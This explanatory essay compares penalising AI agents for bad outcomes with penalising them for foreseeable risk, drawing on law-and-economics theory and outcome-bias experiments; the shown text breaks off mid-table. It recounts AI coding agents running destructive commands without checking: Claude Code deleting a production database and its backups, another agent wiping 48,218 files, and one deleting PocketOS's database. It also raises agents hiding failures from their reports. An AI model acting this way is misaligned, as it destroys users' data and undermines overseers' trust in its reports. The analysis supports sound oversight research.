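# Penalising agents that propose risky actions: by outcome or by foreseeable risk

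## What does it mean to penalise a proposer by outcome or by foreseeable risk?

In many systems built from several AI agents, one agent, the proposer, suggests an action, and another agent or a person decides whether it goes ahead. Whoever runs the system may want to penalise the proposer so that it makes fewer proposals that could fail badly. An outcome penalty applies only if the action fails, while a risk penalty applies to every proposal and depends on the chance of failure that a competent proposer could have estimated at the time. Lawyers and economists have long compared these two schemes for people. For example, the law can penalise a driver for causing an accident or for speeding.

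In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud on the night of 26 February 2026. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything afresh, and he had to stop it and ask the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. That file listed the live platform for the free data-engineering courses he runs as DataTalks.Club. The agent then said it would stop deleting resources one by one and instead run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, because this would be "cleaner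 and simpler". Grigorev let it run the command, which deleted the platform's database, containing two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

Amazon turned out to hold a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours later. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

The agent could be penalised for the day's outage, which is the harm that happened, or for the loss of the students' work, which only Amazon's hidden copy averted. It could also be penalised for proposing to delete everything on a list it had not checked, which would have been the same mistake if the list had held only duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he does not blame Claude, and recalls that it had advised him to keep the new site in a separate Terraform project. He overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He may be right not to blame it,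 but a penalty could still be worth having, because its purpose is to change what the agent proposes next time.

### The path of a proposal

A proposer puts an action forward, an assessor estimates its risk, an approver decides whether it goes ahead, and an executor carries it out, producing a result. One agent or person can hold more than one of these roles. In Grigorev's case, Claude Code was both proposer and executor, Grigorev was the approver, and nobody was the assessor. Grigorev was a lax approver. In his newsletter he writes only that he did not stop the command, while in the interview he remembers thinking that it made sense. He had also earlier been running the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission.

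Keeping the roles apart and attaching penalties to them requires some central control. The schemes compared here are therefore best suited to what Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call "governed" settings, where a single organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. The paper also distinguishes a failure mode, which is a way the system can go wrong, from a risk, which includes how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. For example, "the command could delete the wrong database" describes a failure mode, and someone must estimate its probability and severity before it can be used to set a penalty.

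In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), the legal scholar Steven Shavell sorts legal interventions by their timing. A fence around a reservoir prevents pollution before anyone commits it. A fine for operating a hotel without sprinklers follows the act, whether or not there is a fire. Damages in an accident case come only after harm. For AI agents, the approver's power to refuse corresponds to the fence, and a penalty can come either when the agent makes the proposal or when the result is known. The parallel between a penalty at the proposal stage and the sprinkler fine is a little loose, since the hotel has already acted and the approver may still refuse the proposal.

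### The two penalties defined

Write *H* for the harm that a failure would cause. Let *F* be 1 if the action fails and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the probability of failure as the assessor estimated it beforehand. Then:

- Outcome penalty = *H* × *F*
- Risk penalty = *H* × *p*

The outcome penalty therefore equals either the whole harm or zero. The risk penalty equals the expected harm, whatever happens afterwards.

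Both formulas have exact counterparts in law and economics. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, calls them harm-based and act-based liability. If an act has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of harm, the act-based rule charges $100 for committing it, while the harm-based rule charges $1,000 if the harm occurs. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, describe harm-based sanctions as usual in criminal law and act-based ones as very common in administrative law and regulation.

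Shavell points out that an authority applying the harm-based rule needs to know only the size of the harm, which it can observe after the event. To apply the act-based rule, it also needs to know the probability of harm, and in the many cases where nothing goes wrong, it has to estimate the size of a harm that never happened. Grigorev could count the hours his site was down. To set a risk penalty, he would have had to estimate, before the command ran, how bad the permanent loss of his students' work would be and how likely it was.

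Each rule also has a fault-based version, which charges the proposer only when the expected harm was greater than the benefit. If an act has a benefit of $60 and an expected harm of $100, the proposer is at fault and pays. If the benefit were $150, the proposer would pay nothing, even after an accident. Unless otherwise stated, the penalties below are the plain versions, which apply whether or not the expected harm was greater than the benefit.

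### A worked example

Suppose a proposer has to move a company's database to a new server, and the approver will accept either of two plans. The fast plan is worth 10 to the company and fails 1 time in 100. The slow plan, which includes more checks, is worth 6 and fails 1 time in 1,000. A failure under either plan does 2,000 units of harm, where gains and harms are measured in the same arbitrary units.

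We assume that the company gets the 10 or the 6 even in a run that fails. Shavell describes a firm in the same position, which dumps waste into a river and saves the cost of haulage whether or not the waste does any damage.

The fast plan's expected harm is 2,000 × 1/100 = 20, so its net value is 10 − 20 = −10. The slow plan's expected harm is 2,000 × 1/1,000 = 2, so its net value is 6 − 2 = +4. The company should want the slow plan, and leaving the database where it is would be better than using the fast plan.

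Now give the proposer credit for the plan's worth and subtract one penalty or the other, taking the assessor's estimates to be correct:

| Plan and result | Outcome penalty | Risk penalty | Worth minus outcome penalty | Worth minus risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no failure | 0 | 20 | +10 | −10 |
| Fast, failure | 2,000 | 20 | −1,990 | −10 |
| Slow, no failure | 0 | 2 | +6 | +4 |
| Slow, failure | 2,000 | 2 | −1,994 | +4 |

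Under the outcome penalty, the fast plan scores higher than the slow plan, 10 to 6, whenever nothing goes wrong, which is nearly always. Under the risk penalty, the slow plan scores higher in every run. This works only if someone has already supplied the probabilities 1/100 and 1/1,000, and estimating them is the whole difficulty of the scheme. The bottom row will also seem wrong to some readers, because the proposer scores +4 even though the company has just lost 2,000. A defender of the risk penalty has to accept that result, because the slow plan was the better choice even in the run where it failed.

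### Which risk counts as foreseeable

In the example, the probabilities are given. In practice, "the risk" of a proposal can mean the risk the proposer foresaw, the risk it could have foreseen, or the risk as people judge it once they know the result. These can differ widely.

Moral and legal writers distinguish recklessness, which involves a risk someone foresaw, from negligence, which involves a risk they could have foreseen but didn't. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes, which is reckless, and someone who has never bothered to have the brakes checked, which is negligent. American criminal law makes the same distinction. In the extracts on UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* page, a person who "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk acts recklessly,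 and one who "should be aware" of it acts negligently.

Nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that the agent foresaw the loss of the database, and its stated reason for the command was tidiness. But it could have foreseen the loss with very little effort. HashiCorp's official documentation page *terraform destroy command* gives a variant of the command that shows what Terraform would delete without deleting it. The agent had itself unpacked the old state file, and with that file in place, the list would presumably have included the live database. The probability of failure therefore depended on what someone had checked before judging it. Someone who had checked nothing would see routine tidying with a small chance of a mishap, while someone who had read the list would see that disaster was close to certain.

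This is why the definition of foreseeable risk covers what the proposer knew *or could easily have found out*. If the penalty depended only on what the proposer had noticed, an agent that never checked would be penalised least. The word "easily" leaves room for argument, though. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, did not know that deleting a managed database on Amazon's cloud also deletes its backups. The agent probably should have looked this up, since reading documentation takes it so little effort, but an assessor would have to say where the duty to look stops.

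An agent may also foresee a risk only in part. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* retells a developer's since-deleted post about a cleanup script that Claude Code had written for itself. The script had a safeguard against deleting the contents of linked folders, but it covered only the links at the top level and missed the folders nested below them. The developer says the script deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. If the story is accurate, the agent had anticipated this kind of accident, and a trial run on a few dummy folders might well have exposed the gap.

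### Why the estimate has to come first

An agent's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence of what it foresaw. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the agent as telling the founder, "I guessed instead of verifying". The agent added that it had not read the hosting company's documentation. This admission of negligence may be accurate, but the agent made it after the deletion, when asked about it, and a language model can write such an admission whether or not anything like a guess came before the deletion.

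Human assessors have a similar problem called hindsight bias. Once they know that something happened, they judge it to have been more probable all along. Suppose the fast plan fails, and an assessor who knows this puts its earlier risk at 50 per cent. The charge is then 1,000 when it should have been 20. If the same assessor judges the runs that went well to have been safe enough, the charge for those drops towards 0. The risk penalty then becomes an approximate outcome penalty, with the added cost of paying an assessor.

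The remedy is to write the estimate down, with the time and the information available, before the action runs, and not change it afterwards. Every proposal needs an estimate, because the 99 fast migrations that go well each incur a penalty of 20 too, and nobody will think to go back and assess them. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture with no test results so far, Sharma and Shah (2026) want an agent system to be able to show what confidence there was before and after execution, and who had the authority to request or approve an action. A log that recorded this would hold most of what a risk penalty needs, apart from a figure for the harm.

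### How a penalty acts on an AI agent

A fine works on people because they want to keep their money. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a penalty has to affect it some other way, either during training or during use.

In training, the penalty can be part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and feedback. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a language model, the policy lies in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After the agent tries an action, the training program returns a number, the reward, and changes the weights so that actions with a better reward than usual become more probable and those with a worse one become less probable. Over many trials, this pushes the policy towards whatever earns the highest average reward. The two right-hand columns of the table show such rewards.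 When the migration agent picks the fast plan, the outcome penalty gives it a reward of +10 almost every time and −1,990 on rare occasions, while the risk penalty gives it −10 every time. The agent learns only from the rewards for the actions it tried and is never shown the true average. When a task takes many steps, the training program also has to work out which step led to a bad reward, a problem that researchers call credit assignment.

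Rewards shape an agent's willingness to take risks even when nobody intends it. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment agent whose cautious user approves only of safe bets. The agent learns to make safe bets, and over the years the user almost certainly ends up with much lower returns.

Once an agent is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, so a penalty no longer changes its policy, but it can still change what the agent is allowed to do. An operator might give the migration agent a risk budget of 100 a week. If a fast plan uses 20 and a slow plan uses 2, the agent can propose five fast migrations or fifty slow ones before it has to stop or ask a person. With outcome penalties, the budget stays untouched until the first failure, which uses up twenty weeks' worth at once. A reputation score works similarly. An approver checks a low-scoring agent's proposals more closely or sends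 the work to another agent. If the agent can see its remaining budget or its score, it may also plan around them, which could help or do harm.

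## When do the two penalties give the same incentive?

An outcome penalty of 2,000 applied in one run out of a hundred averages the same as a risk penalty of 20 applied in every run. If the proposer cares only about its average payoff, and a few other assumptions hold, the two penalties lead it to the same choices. Which penalty is used matters when one of those assumptions fails.

### The equivalence

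Let *w* be what a plan is worth, with *p* and *H* standing, as before, for the probability of failure and the harm it does. Under the outcome penalty, the proposer ends up with *w* if the plan works and *w* − *H* if it fails. Its average payoff is:

(1 − *p*) × *w* + *p* × (*w* − *H*) = *w* − *pH*

Under the risk penalty, the proposer gets *w* − *pH* every time, which is also its average payoff under the outcome penalty. A risk-neutral proposer, which ranks plans only by average payoff, therefore ranks them the same way under both penalties. Since *w* − *pH* is also the plan's net value to the company, the proposer picks the plan the company would pick. In the migration example, the average payoff is −10 for the fast plan and +4 for the slow plan under either penalty.

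Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, state the same result for legal sanctions: a fine equal to the actual harm, or a fine for the dangerous act equal to the expected harm, can in principle deter people equally well. Garoupa and Obidzinski point out that sanctions for acts fall on more people but are smaller. Over 1,000 fast migrations, a proposer would expect to incur ten penalties of 2,000 if penalised by outcome, or a thousand penalties of 20 if penalised by foreseeable risk, for a total of 20,000 either way.

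If the agent is risk-neutral, the company arguably needs no assessor. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring what such an agent does. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains that the employer can in effect rent the business to the agent for a fixed sum and let the agent keep whatever it makes. The agent then bears every gain and loss, so choosing well is in its own interest. A proposer that receives the worth of its plan and loses 2,000 for each failure is in much the same position. Any argument for a risk penalty must therefore rest on how real proposers and real penalties differ from this ideal.

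The two penalties give the same incentive only if nothing limits the size of the penalty, the company detects every failure, the proposer and assessor agree on the probabilities, and the proposer is risk neutral. *Act-Based Sanctions* (Obidzinski, 2016) adds that the incentives also differ when punishment is costly or when offenders can invest in avoidance.

### A limit on the penalty

A firm can lose no more than its assets. AI agents face similar limits, because a training program may keep rewards within a fixed range, and an agent already in use has a limited budget or reputation to lose. If the largest possible penalty is *C*, the fast plan yields an average of 10 − *C*/100 and the slow plan an average of 6 − *C*/1,000.

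| Largest possible outcome penalty | Fast plan, average payoff | Slow plan, average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −10 | +4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | +5 |
| 444 | +5.56 | +5.56 |
| 100 | +9 | +5.9 |

The proposer does equally well with either plan when *C* is about 444, and better with the fast plan when *C* is lower. Between 444 and 1,000, it prefers the slow plan but would still propose the fast one if that were the only plan available, and the company would expect to lose 10. The weekly risk budget of 100 described earlier would act as a cap if the operator cancelled any debt left at the end of the week.

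The risk penalties of 20 and 2 are within all of these caps. Any cap above 6 would give the slow plan the higher return, because the fast plan would then return less than 4.

Shavell makes the same comparison for a person who gains 50 from an act with a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 of harm. A sanction for the harm deters him only if he has assets of at least 500, while a sanction for the act deters him if he has 50. Shavell suggests this is partly why the law regulates the safety of cinemas and nuclear power stations in advance, since an accident at either could cause harm far greater than its owner's assets.

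The threshold of 444 depends on the plans' worth and their probabilities of failure, not on the size of the harm. Suppose failures were ten times rarer and did ten times the harm. The expected harms and the risk penalties would stay the same, at 20 and 2, but the outcome penalty would now have to exceed 4,444. A cap on penalties therefore weakens the outcome penalty most when failures are rare and disastrous, and an agent trained under a low cap may learn to choose the riskier plan.

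### Failures that nobody notices

A migration might corrupt a few hundred customer records that nobody opens for a year. Suppose the company detects a failure with probability *q*. The proposer gets 10 − 20*q* on average from the fast plan and 6 − 2*q* from the slow plan, so the proposer does better with the fast plan if the company detects fewer than two in nine failures.

The standard remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, is to set the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection. A company that notices one failure in four would charge 8,000 for each one it notices, which brings the average back to 2,000 per failure but makes the penalty more likely to hit a cap.

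The remedy is also more complicated if some failures are easier to detect than others. The fast plan leaves out checks, and those may be the ones that would have revealed the corrupted records. If the company notices every failure of the slow plan but only one in ten failures of the fast plan, it has to charge 2,000 for a slow-plan failure it notices and 20,000 for a fast-plan one. A proposer facing a 20,000 penalty has a strong reason to hide a failure. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, argue that harsher punishment can lead to more crime, because offenders work harder to escape it. They find that regulation before the event, where feasible, weakens that motive.

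A company can also blame the proposer for a failure it did not cause. Suppose a faulty disk brings down the database in 1 run in 200, whichever plan the proposer chose, and the company penalises the proposer 2,000 each time. This lowers the average reward for each plan by 10. The slow plan's average reward is now −6, so the proposer does better by proposing nothing. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in worthwhile activities.

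Detection is much less of a problem for a risk penalty, because every proposal goes to the approver and the company can apply the penalty then. This assumes that the agent cannot act without making a proposal, and that the proposal accurately describes what the agent will do.

### Disagreement about the risk

Suppose the proposer believes the fast plan fails 1 time in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100. It expects to lose 2 on average from an outcome penalty of 2,000, so it values the fast plan at +8 and the slow plan at +4, and proposes the fast one. A risk penalty based on the true rate would subtract 20 from the fast plan's value, so the proposer would choose the slow plan instead.

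*The structure of fines in the light of political competition* (Langlais and Obidzinski, 2014) shows that an outcome penalty can also correct for a disagreement about the risk, if the authority multiplies the penalty by the ratio of its own estimate to the offender's. In this case the ratio is 10, so the company would charge 20,000 for a failure of the fast plan. The two penalties can therefore still give the same incentive when the estimates differ. But the company now needs both its own estimate of the risk and the proposer's, so the outcome penalty loses its main practical advantage, which was that the company only had to know the size of the harm.

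If the assessor is wrong, the outcome penalty does better. An assessor who thinks that the fast plan fails 1 time in 1,000 will set a penalty of 2, and the proposer will then choose that plan even if it knows the true risk. Under an outcome penalty, the proposer would have acted on what it knew. In an example from Shavell, the state may have no idea how likely someone is to step on a live wire that a person has left exposed, so it does better to penalise that person only if harm occurs. Shavell also gives an example of the opposite case, in which the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not. The threat of a later penalty will hardly affect the users, so it makes more sense to regulate the insecticide or warn them.

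### A proposer that dislikes risk

A risk-averse proposer prefers a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. Suppose it regards a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 2,000 as being as bad as losing 7 for certain. Under the outcome penalty, the slow plan is worth 6 − 7 = −1 to the proposer, so it proposes nothing and the company misses an expected gain of 4. Under the risk penalty, the proposer pays 2, keeps 4, and proposes the plan.

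The company could reduce the outcome penalty to allow for this, but it would have to know how strongly the proposer dislikes risk. It could also use the fault-based version. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who behave responsibly under such a rule do not risk a sanction, provided the authority judges fault correctly. The slow plan is worth more than its expected harm, so its proposer would pay nothing even if it failed. The proposer of a failed fast plan would pay 2,000.

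Under fault-based penalties, people tend to take too many precautions if the authority sometimes finds fault by mistake. A migration agent, for example, might add checks that aren't worth the time they take. Judging fault by the care taken can also encourage too much of an activity. Polinsky and Shavell's example is a careful driver who pays nothing for accidents and so has no reason to drive fewer miles. Similarly, if the company checks only whether the agent used the slow plan, the agent has no reason to skip a migration worth 1 whose expected harm is 2.

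### Which sanctions suit which harms

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who applies it, and its timing. He takes the variety of methods in use as a sign that lawmakers understand, to some degree, that different harms call for different deterrents. Polinsky and Shavell draw on that article to compare sanctions for acts with sanctions for harm. Limited assets and risk aversion favour sanctions for acts, for the reasons given above, while difficulty in estimating the expected harm favours sanctions for harm. Ease of detection can favour either. An inspector may find it easier to check a ship's tanks than to work out which ship leaked oil, but the police will catch a driver who has crashed more easily than one who is only speeding.

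Garoupa and Obidzinski go further and give six conditions that favour sanctions for harm. Each has a rough counterpart for a proposing agent.

- It is important to acquire information about the act. A migration agent can find out what a command will delete before proposing it. An outcome penalty gives it a reason to do so, because looking makes a failure less likely. A fixed charge for the command gives it none.
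- It is worth taking steps to avoid the harm. Suppose that, once the company has accepted the slow plan, the agent can run a last check that costs it 0.5 and halves the chance of failure. This lowers its expected outcome penalty from 2 to 1, so it gains 0.5 by checking. If it has already paid a risk penalty of 2, it only loses the 0.5.
- Offenders can generally pay. In the migration example, this means that the largest possible penalty is comfortably above 444, or above 1,000 if the fast plan might be the only one on offer.
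- Punishment is especially costly. If every penalty means suspending the agent while someone reviews its permissions, ten suspensions are much cheaper than a thousand. This matters little in training, where subtracting a number from a reward costs almost nothing.
- The law is expensive or difficult to change. Someone has to revise a list of risk charges whenever the agent gets a new tool or the database software changes, whereas the rule that the agent pays for the harm can stay as it is.
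- Offenders know more than the government about the losses they may cause. An agent that has just been through the database may know more about what could go wrong than an assessor who reads a summary of the plan.

These conditions can easily conflict. An agent with full access to a company's systems will often know more than its assessor, which favours the outcome penalty. But its worst failures may do far more harm than any penalty could match, which favours the risk penalty. The six conditions also come from a model in which a person decides whether to commit a single harmful act, so they may not fully apply to an agent that chooses among several plans.

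### When the result belongs in the penalty

A risk penalty can fail to encourage precautions that the assessor cannot verify. Suppose two agents both submit the slow plan. One has carried out the checks that the plan describes, while the other has only written them down, so its plan actually fails 1 time in 100. An assessor who sees only the text charges each of them 2, so the second agent avoids the work without a larger penalty. Under an outcome penalty, skipping the checks raises its expected penalty from 2 to 20, so a risk-neutral agent would carry them out as long as they cost it less than 18.

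Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved a general result that covers this case, now known as the informativeness principle. When an employer cannot see how hard an agent works and has to base the agent's pay on imperfect signals, an additional signal can improve the contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing signals do not.

Here the existing signal is the text of the proposal, and the additional signal is whether the migration failed. For the same text, failure is ten times as likely if the agent skipped the checks, so the penalty should depend on the result. If the assessor had instead watched the agent carry out every check and knew everything the agent knew, whether the migration failed would be a matter of luck. A penalty for failure would then expose the agent to risk without giving the company any information about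 the agent's conduct.

The theory also gives an idea of how much each result should count. In the version of the model in Holmström's lecture, where the agent is either diligent or not, its pay rises and falls with this quantity:

1 − (probability of the result if the agent was careless) / (probability of the result if it was careful)

For a failed migration this comes to 1 − 0.01/0.001 = −9, and for a successful one 1 − 0.99/0.999 ≈ +0.009. The careful agent should therefore get a very small bonus for each success and a large deduction for each failure, even though it will sometimes fail through no fault of its own.

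The penalty may need to depend less on the amount of harm than on whether harm occurred. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, the householder can make a break-in less likely but cannot affect how much the burglars take. The best policy then makes the householder pay a fixed amount after any break-in, and the insurer covers the rest. Similarly, the migration agent's checks may affect whether the database fails but not how many customers are using it at the time. By this reasoning, a risk-averse agent should pay the same sum for any failure, and the company should bear the variation in losses.

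The penalty should also take into account any information about the cause. Holmström's 1979 article describes a repairman whose machine may break down because of a part he maintains or one he can't control. The contract works better if the employer can tell which part failed and pays him more when it was the one he couldn't control. Similarly, after a failed migration, the company could check whether a disk was faulty or whether other customers of the same cloud provider had trouble that night.

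The principle matters most for agents that are averse to risk, since a risk-neutral agent with no cap on its losses needs no monitoring. It shows that an informative signal has some value if it costs nothing to obtain, but not how much. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb argue that the gains from greater precision can fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens, which might justify leaving some luck in people's pay. The principle supports basing the penalty partly on the result, but it also supports using an estimate made beforehand if that estimate reflects something about the agent's conduct that the result does not.

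### The cost of assessing every proposal

Over 1,000 slow migrations, the company would expect one failure. It would have to investigate only that failure to apply an outcome penalty, but assess all 1,000 proposals to apply a risk penalty. Shavell thinks courts would plausibly face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to deal with dangerous behaviour in general, not just the accidents it causes.

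Whether the extra assessments are worth paying for depends on what they prevent. Suppose the largest possible penalty is 400. An outcome penalty then leads the proposer to choose the fast plan, which has a net value of −10 to the company. A risk penalty leads it to choose the slow plan, which is worth +4 before the cost of assessment. The company could get 0 by forbidding migrations, so it should pay at most 4 for each assessment. An AI model that reads proposals might well cost less than that, and the accuracy of its estimates would then matter more than their price.

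Investigating a failure also has a cost. Polinsky and Shavell would add the cost of imposing a fine to the fine itself, because the offender's choice caused both that cost and the harm. If each investigation costs 50 and the company detects every failure, the outcome penalty should be 2,050.

The company can also save money by assessing proposals at random. If it assesses 1 in 20 and multiplies the charge by 20, a fast plan costs the proposer 400 if picked, and a slow plan costs 40. The average charges are still 20 and 2, and both charges fit under a cap of 400. The proposer must not be able to predict which proposals the company will pick, and a risk-averse proposer would prefer a small charge every time. Holmström mentions random checks as a way to save on information, along with the common practice of gathering more only after a bad result. Waiting for a bad result saves money because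 bad results are rare, but it makes hindsight bias more likely.

Regulators often save effort by regulating only precautions that are easy to judge. Shavell observes that they require hotels to have sprinklers and marked fire exits, but do not usually consider how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. An operator could likewise set a standard penalty for any command that deletes a live database, without assessing each plan. The penalty would not depend on whether the agent had first looked at what the command would delete, so it would not encourage the check that Claude Code did not make before it deleted Grigorev's database.

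## Why do evaluators punish bad luck, and are they ever right to?

Suppose agents at two similar companies each propose the slow plan, in the same words and after the same checks. One migration succeeds and the other destroys the database. Under a risk penalty, each agent receives a penalty of 2, which the assessor recorded before either command ran. The manager who has just lost a database may still want to penalise the unlucky agent more.

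She could make two mistakes. Hindsight bias might lead her to put the plan's risk at 1 in 10 when it was 1 in 1,000, which would raise the charge from 2 to 200. Or she might show outcome bias, accepting that the risk was 1 in 1,000 but charging 200 anyway because the database is gone. The written estimate protects her only from the first mistake, because in the second she doesn't dispute the risk.

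### Experiments with known odds

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked them to estimate the probability that people who didn't know the ending would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether results also affect how people judge a decision when its probabilities are not in doubt, so they gave participants everything relevant that the decision-maker had known and then told them the result.

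In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher after a success 44 per cent of the time, higher after a failure 9 per cent of the time, and the same otherwise. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many repeated the answer they remembered giving earlier, so the experiment may well have understated the effect of outcomes on ratings.

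Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken into account how the decisions turned out. Seven said no, but all seven had still favoured the decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but they had rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher than failures.

Medical decisions are complicated, and the students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore also used simple gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to +30, participants rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An agent that proposes the slow plan might similarly lose credit because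 another team took the fast one and nothing went wrong.

Results can also distort a reputation. In another of the experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards, and that each of them would get $20 if the card drawn was red. The ordinary deck was half red, and nobody knew the mixture in the mystery deck. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a slight mistake if the first card was red, because that was a reason to stay with the mystery deck, but it was correct if the first card was black. Among students whose willingness to let the classmate choose again changed, 13 of 14 became more willing after the classmate won and 12 of 15 became less willing after the classmate lost, so they gave more trust to the classmate who had reasoned worse. An operator who adjusts an agent's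 reputation score after each result could easily do the same.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each person read only one version. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient himself had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Even after a death, people on average thought the decision more right than wrong. The gaps between success and death were 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The original gaps were 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison is rough because the design changed.

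Unlike in the original study, only 44 participants in the replication said that they should not take the outcome into account. Those 44 still showed the bias, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, but most of the others thought that outcomes should count. This makes it harder to call the effect a bias, since these people were apparently judging the way they thought they should. Some of them may have thought the question was about the operation's possible outcomes, which any sensible judge would consider.

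### Paying to punish bad luck

Questionnaire ratings are free, but in the laboratory game in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), people paid for the punishments they chose. A principal had $7 and won another $6 if a die showed one of her winning numbers. She started with one winning number, and her partner, who had $13, could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many he had bought and how the die had fallen, she could take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took. Because she already knew how many numbers he had bought, she could learn nothing more about his effort from the roll.

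Principals took away 36 cents less for each number their partner had bought. But for the same purchase, they took away 67 cents less after a win than after a loss. Winning the roll therefore saved a partner nearly as much as buying two more numbers.

In another version, principals decided before seeing the roll. Each extra number then saved the partner 57 cents, which suggests that principals judge effort more accurately when they don't know the result. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100, and more often by a stricter calculation.

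If knowing the result distorts judgement, people could choose not to know it. Brownback and Kuhn gave principals that choice, and nearly 90 per cent looked at the roll when looking was free, while 30 per cent looked when it cost 25 cents. Principals given this choice took away only 7 cents less for each extra number, a weaker response to effort than in either of the other versions. When partners controlled the information instead, they revealed 85 per cent of wins and 46 per cent of losses, evidently because they expected principals to be biased. An agent that writes its own incident reports would also be able to withhold bad results.

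Outcome bias can persist even when the person judging has nothing at stake. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who gained or lost nothing from the die but could pay to punish partners. They took away 28 cents less after a win and 20 cents less for each number the partner had bought as effort. Relative to the effect of effort, this bias was as large as the principals'. A company that moves the decision from the injured department to an outside assessor should therefore not expect outcome bias to go away. Disappointment also cannot be the whole explanation, since these people had lost nothing.

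Brownback and Kuhn suspected that people take luck as a sign of character. They showed another 100 people a single round and offered them $1 for guessing, to within 0.1, how many numbers the partner in that round bought on average over the whole session. A win raised their guesses by 0.16, while each number bought in that round raised them by 0.46, so people did think lucky partners were more generous in general. But this can explain only part of the extra punishment, because a win affected the guesses about as much as a third of a number bought, whereas it affected outsiders' punishments as much as 1.4 numbers.

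Baron and Hershey suggest some other causes. One is that people may apply "bad results come from bad decisions", a good rule of thumb in daily life, where it doesn't hold. Another is that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. To test the second idea, they asked participants how important each argument was. After a failure, participants gave more weight to the arguments against surgery when the physician had made the decision, but not when the patient had, so attention explains at most part of the effect.

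The experiments suggest that a company should withhold the result from the assessor rather than trust the assessor to ignore it. American law sometimes does this. Brownback and Kuhn point out that most states bar jurors from learning whether a plaintiff has already received compensation for the loss.

### From a bad result to a finding of negligence

After a real failure, people rarely agree on what the odds were, and knowing the result can change how risky they think the decision was. Kneer and Skoczeń studied this effect in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money meant for flood barriers on the pickers' kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while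 in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

Each participant read one ending. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more probable, and that Ms Russel was more negligent, more to blame and more deserving of punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń then estimated how much of the effect on blame and punishment passed through the ratings of probability and negligence. Nearly all of the effect on blame did. Participants who knew about the flood thought Ms Russel had more reason to expect one, so they found her more negligent and blamed her more. Only about a third of the effect on punishment passed through those ratings, and the rest looked like a direct response to the deaths.

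They also tried to reduce the effect. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the ratings were after the flood than after the dry season in three versions of the experiment.

| Version of the flood story | Probability | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants read one ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Participants estimated the probability first, then read the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
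| An expert stated that the probability had been 5 per cent | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

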